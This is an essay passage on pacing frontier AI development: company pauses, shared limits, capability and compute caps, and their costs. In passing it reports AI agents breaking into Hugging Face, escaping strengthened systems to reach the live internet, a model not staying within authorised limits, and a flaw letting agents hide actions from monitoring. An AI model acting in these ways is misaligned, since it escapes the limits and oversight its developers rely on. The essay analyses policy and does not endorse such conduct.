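The weakness of a lone freeze helps to explain why Anthropic removed from its safety policy, in February 2026, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. But a pause without a lead may still be useful. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out of the race can put its resources into safety research for everyone, and can refuse to be the one that causes the disaster.

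OpenAI did pause some of its work, but only briefly. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it suspended research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it tested smaller ones. It used the time to isolate its training computers and extend its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

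In September another research model got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It had teams of agents try to escape from the strengthened systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

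Late in September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model reportedly close to Astra in ability at about a fifth of the cost. An attacker who relies on repeated attempts could therefore make about five times as many with Sol for the same money. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the shelving only briefly delayed public access to a stronger Astra.

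On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety work, but smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

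These pauses were delays rather than caps, because both companies intended to go past the level where they had stopped. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 6% in 11 days, 8% in two weeks and 27% in six weeks. The pauses held back less growth than this, because other work continued.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that a company has paused. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the training begin. Anthropic would decide for itself when its safety work was good enough. The post accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company's October prospectus for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

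### Why rivals might agree to hold back

A shared limit would avoid the main weakness of a lone freeze. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down.

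Carlsmith argues that the incentives may still allow such an agreement when the race itself could kill everyone. People often assume they don't, because they think each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence runs a 50% risk of human extinction. The risk is 60% if its competitor builds it first and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose the country values a future it dominates at 1, extinction at 0 and a future shared with its competitor at *m*. If the competitor holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*m*. Holding back is then better when *m* is above about 0.56, so each country can prefer to hold back as long as it doesn't find sharing the future much worse than dominating it. If the competitor rushes, rushing is better.

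The two countries could therefore settle into either mutual restraint or a race, depending on what each expects of the other. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will chase a hare if he expects the other to leave. Evidence that the other side is keeping to the agreement then removes much of the need for penalties. Carlsmith acknowledges that such evidence won't persuade a government to hold back if it thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero.

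### Limits on ability and on speed

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of ability. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one commentator compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car, and a pause to stepping on the brakes. Another supports pacing but has no idea how to measure the speed limit. This sums up the problem well, because the letter calls for the means to slow down but leaves the choice of level for later.

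In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His November sequel proposes a law under which an agency would set ability thresholds and could block the training or use of models that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers this to limits on computing power but gives no values for the thresholds.

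He also wants to slow the use of AIs to build their successors. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly one model follows another. If developers need six months to build each generation, a 90-day wait extends this to nine months at most. If AIs cut the six months to one, the same wait extends that to four. So the rule would make a modest difference now and a large one if AI development sped up suddenly. These figures assume that all work on the next model stops during the wait, although people and older AIs could continue it.

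On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

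Different companies could calculate perplexity on the same text, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures. But a better harness, more attempts or a web browser can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, so a perplexity limit would miss most of the gains after release. It also isn't obvious what perplexity corresponds to human-level intelligence. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, and says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

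### Limits on computing power

Other proposals limit the computing power used in training (training compute), which an inspector can estimate before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Researchers measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Miotti (2023) drafted a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of training compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025) proposes a new international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would agree the limit with member countries. Those countries would then make it law, and chips would report their use directly to the agency.

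The draft by the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives more specific figures. Inspectors would monitor training runs of 10²² FLOP or more. The drafters chose this figure because it takes about a week on 16 H100s, a powerful kind of AI chip, so hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident. The arithmetic works if each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption:

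16 × 10¹⁵ × 604,800 seconds ≈ 10²² operations.

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would take about two and a half weeks.

So the figure is based on what inspectors can supervise without bothering hobbyists, not on an estimate of where AI becomes dangerous. The drafters say they would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the resulting system. Since nobody knows what level is dangerous, it makes sense to start monitoring far below any likely one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, which are 30 and 2,000 times the monitoring threshold.

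The draft accepts that people will keep using existing open models, because nobody could collect all the copies. But it bans further training of them with more than 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large modifications. Smaller modifications could still matter. At Toolformer's 0.1% of the original training compute, modifying a model of GPT-4's size would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the limit, and a new harness would require no training.

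Better algorithms let people do more within any limit on computing power. Suppose that every year they halve the computing power needed for a given ability. After five years, 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²³ today, which is slightly more than GPT-3 took to train.

Aguirre replies that the agency can lower the limit. But to keep ability constant, the agency would have to divide the 10²² threshold by about 1,000 after ten years. The same 16 chips could then reach it in ten minutes, and hobbyists would cross it by accident. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on algorithms to avoid this. Policing research seems harder than policing chips, because a few people can develop an idea on small computers and explain it in an email.

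Chips are easier to control because few companies supply them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes two ways to build a "pause button". Governments could restrict who gets the chips through licences and export controls, or the hardware could require authorisation before a large cluster exceeds a set amount of computing. Either method would need to cover chips that people already own, and to detect a developer who splits a large training run into smaller ones.

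Limits on ability are harder to verify from outside, so Amodei wants evaluators to work inside every leading company with access similar to an employee's. In an early trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators hadn't verified this.

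### What a shared limit would cost

Supporters of pacing mostly want progress in medicine, science and chatbots to continue, and much of it could come from models below the limit. A cure that needs a stronger model would have to wait. Based on Carlsmith's estimate of yearly deaths, waiting a few years could be worth a small reduction in the risk of losing control, but waiting several decades might not be.

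Carlsmith is more worried about how governments would enforce a limit. An international body that decides who may build advanced AI could concentrate power dangerously. If only some countries kept to the limit, authoritarian governments might gain an advantage. A long freeze could also let improvements accumulate, so that lifting it would cause a sudden jump in ability that nobody had prepared for.

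How serious these drawbacks are depends on how long the limit has to last. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes developers can build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.
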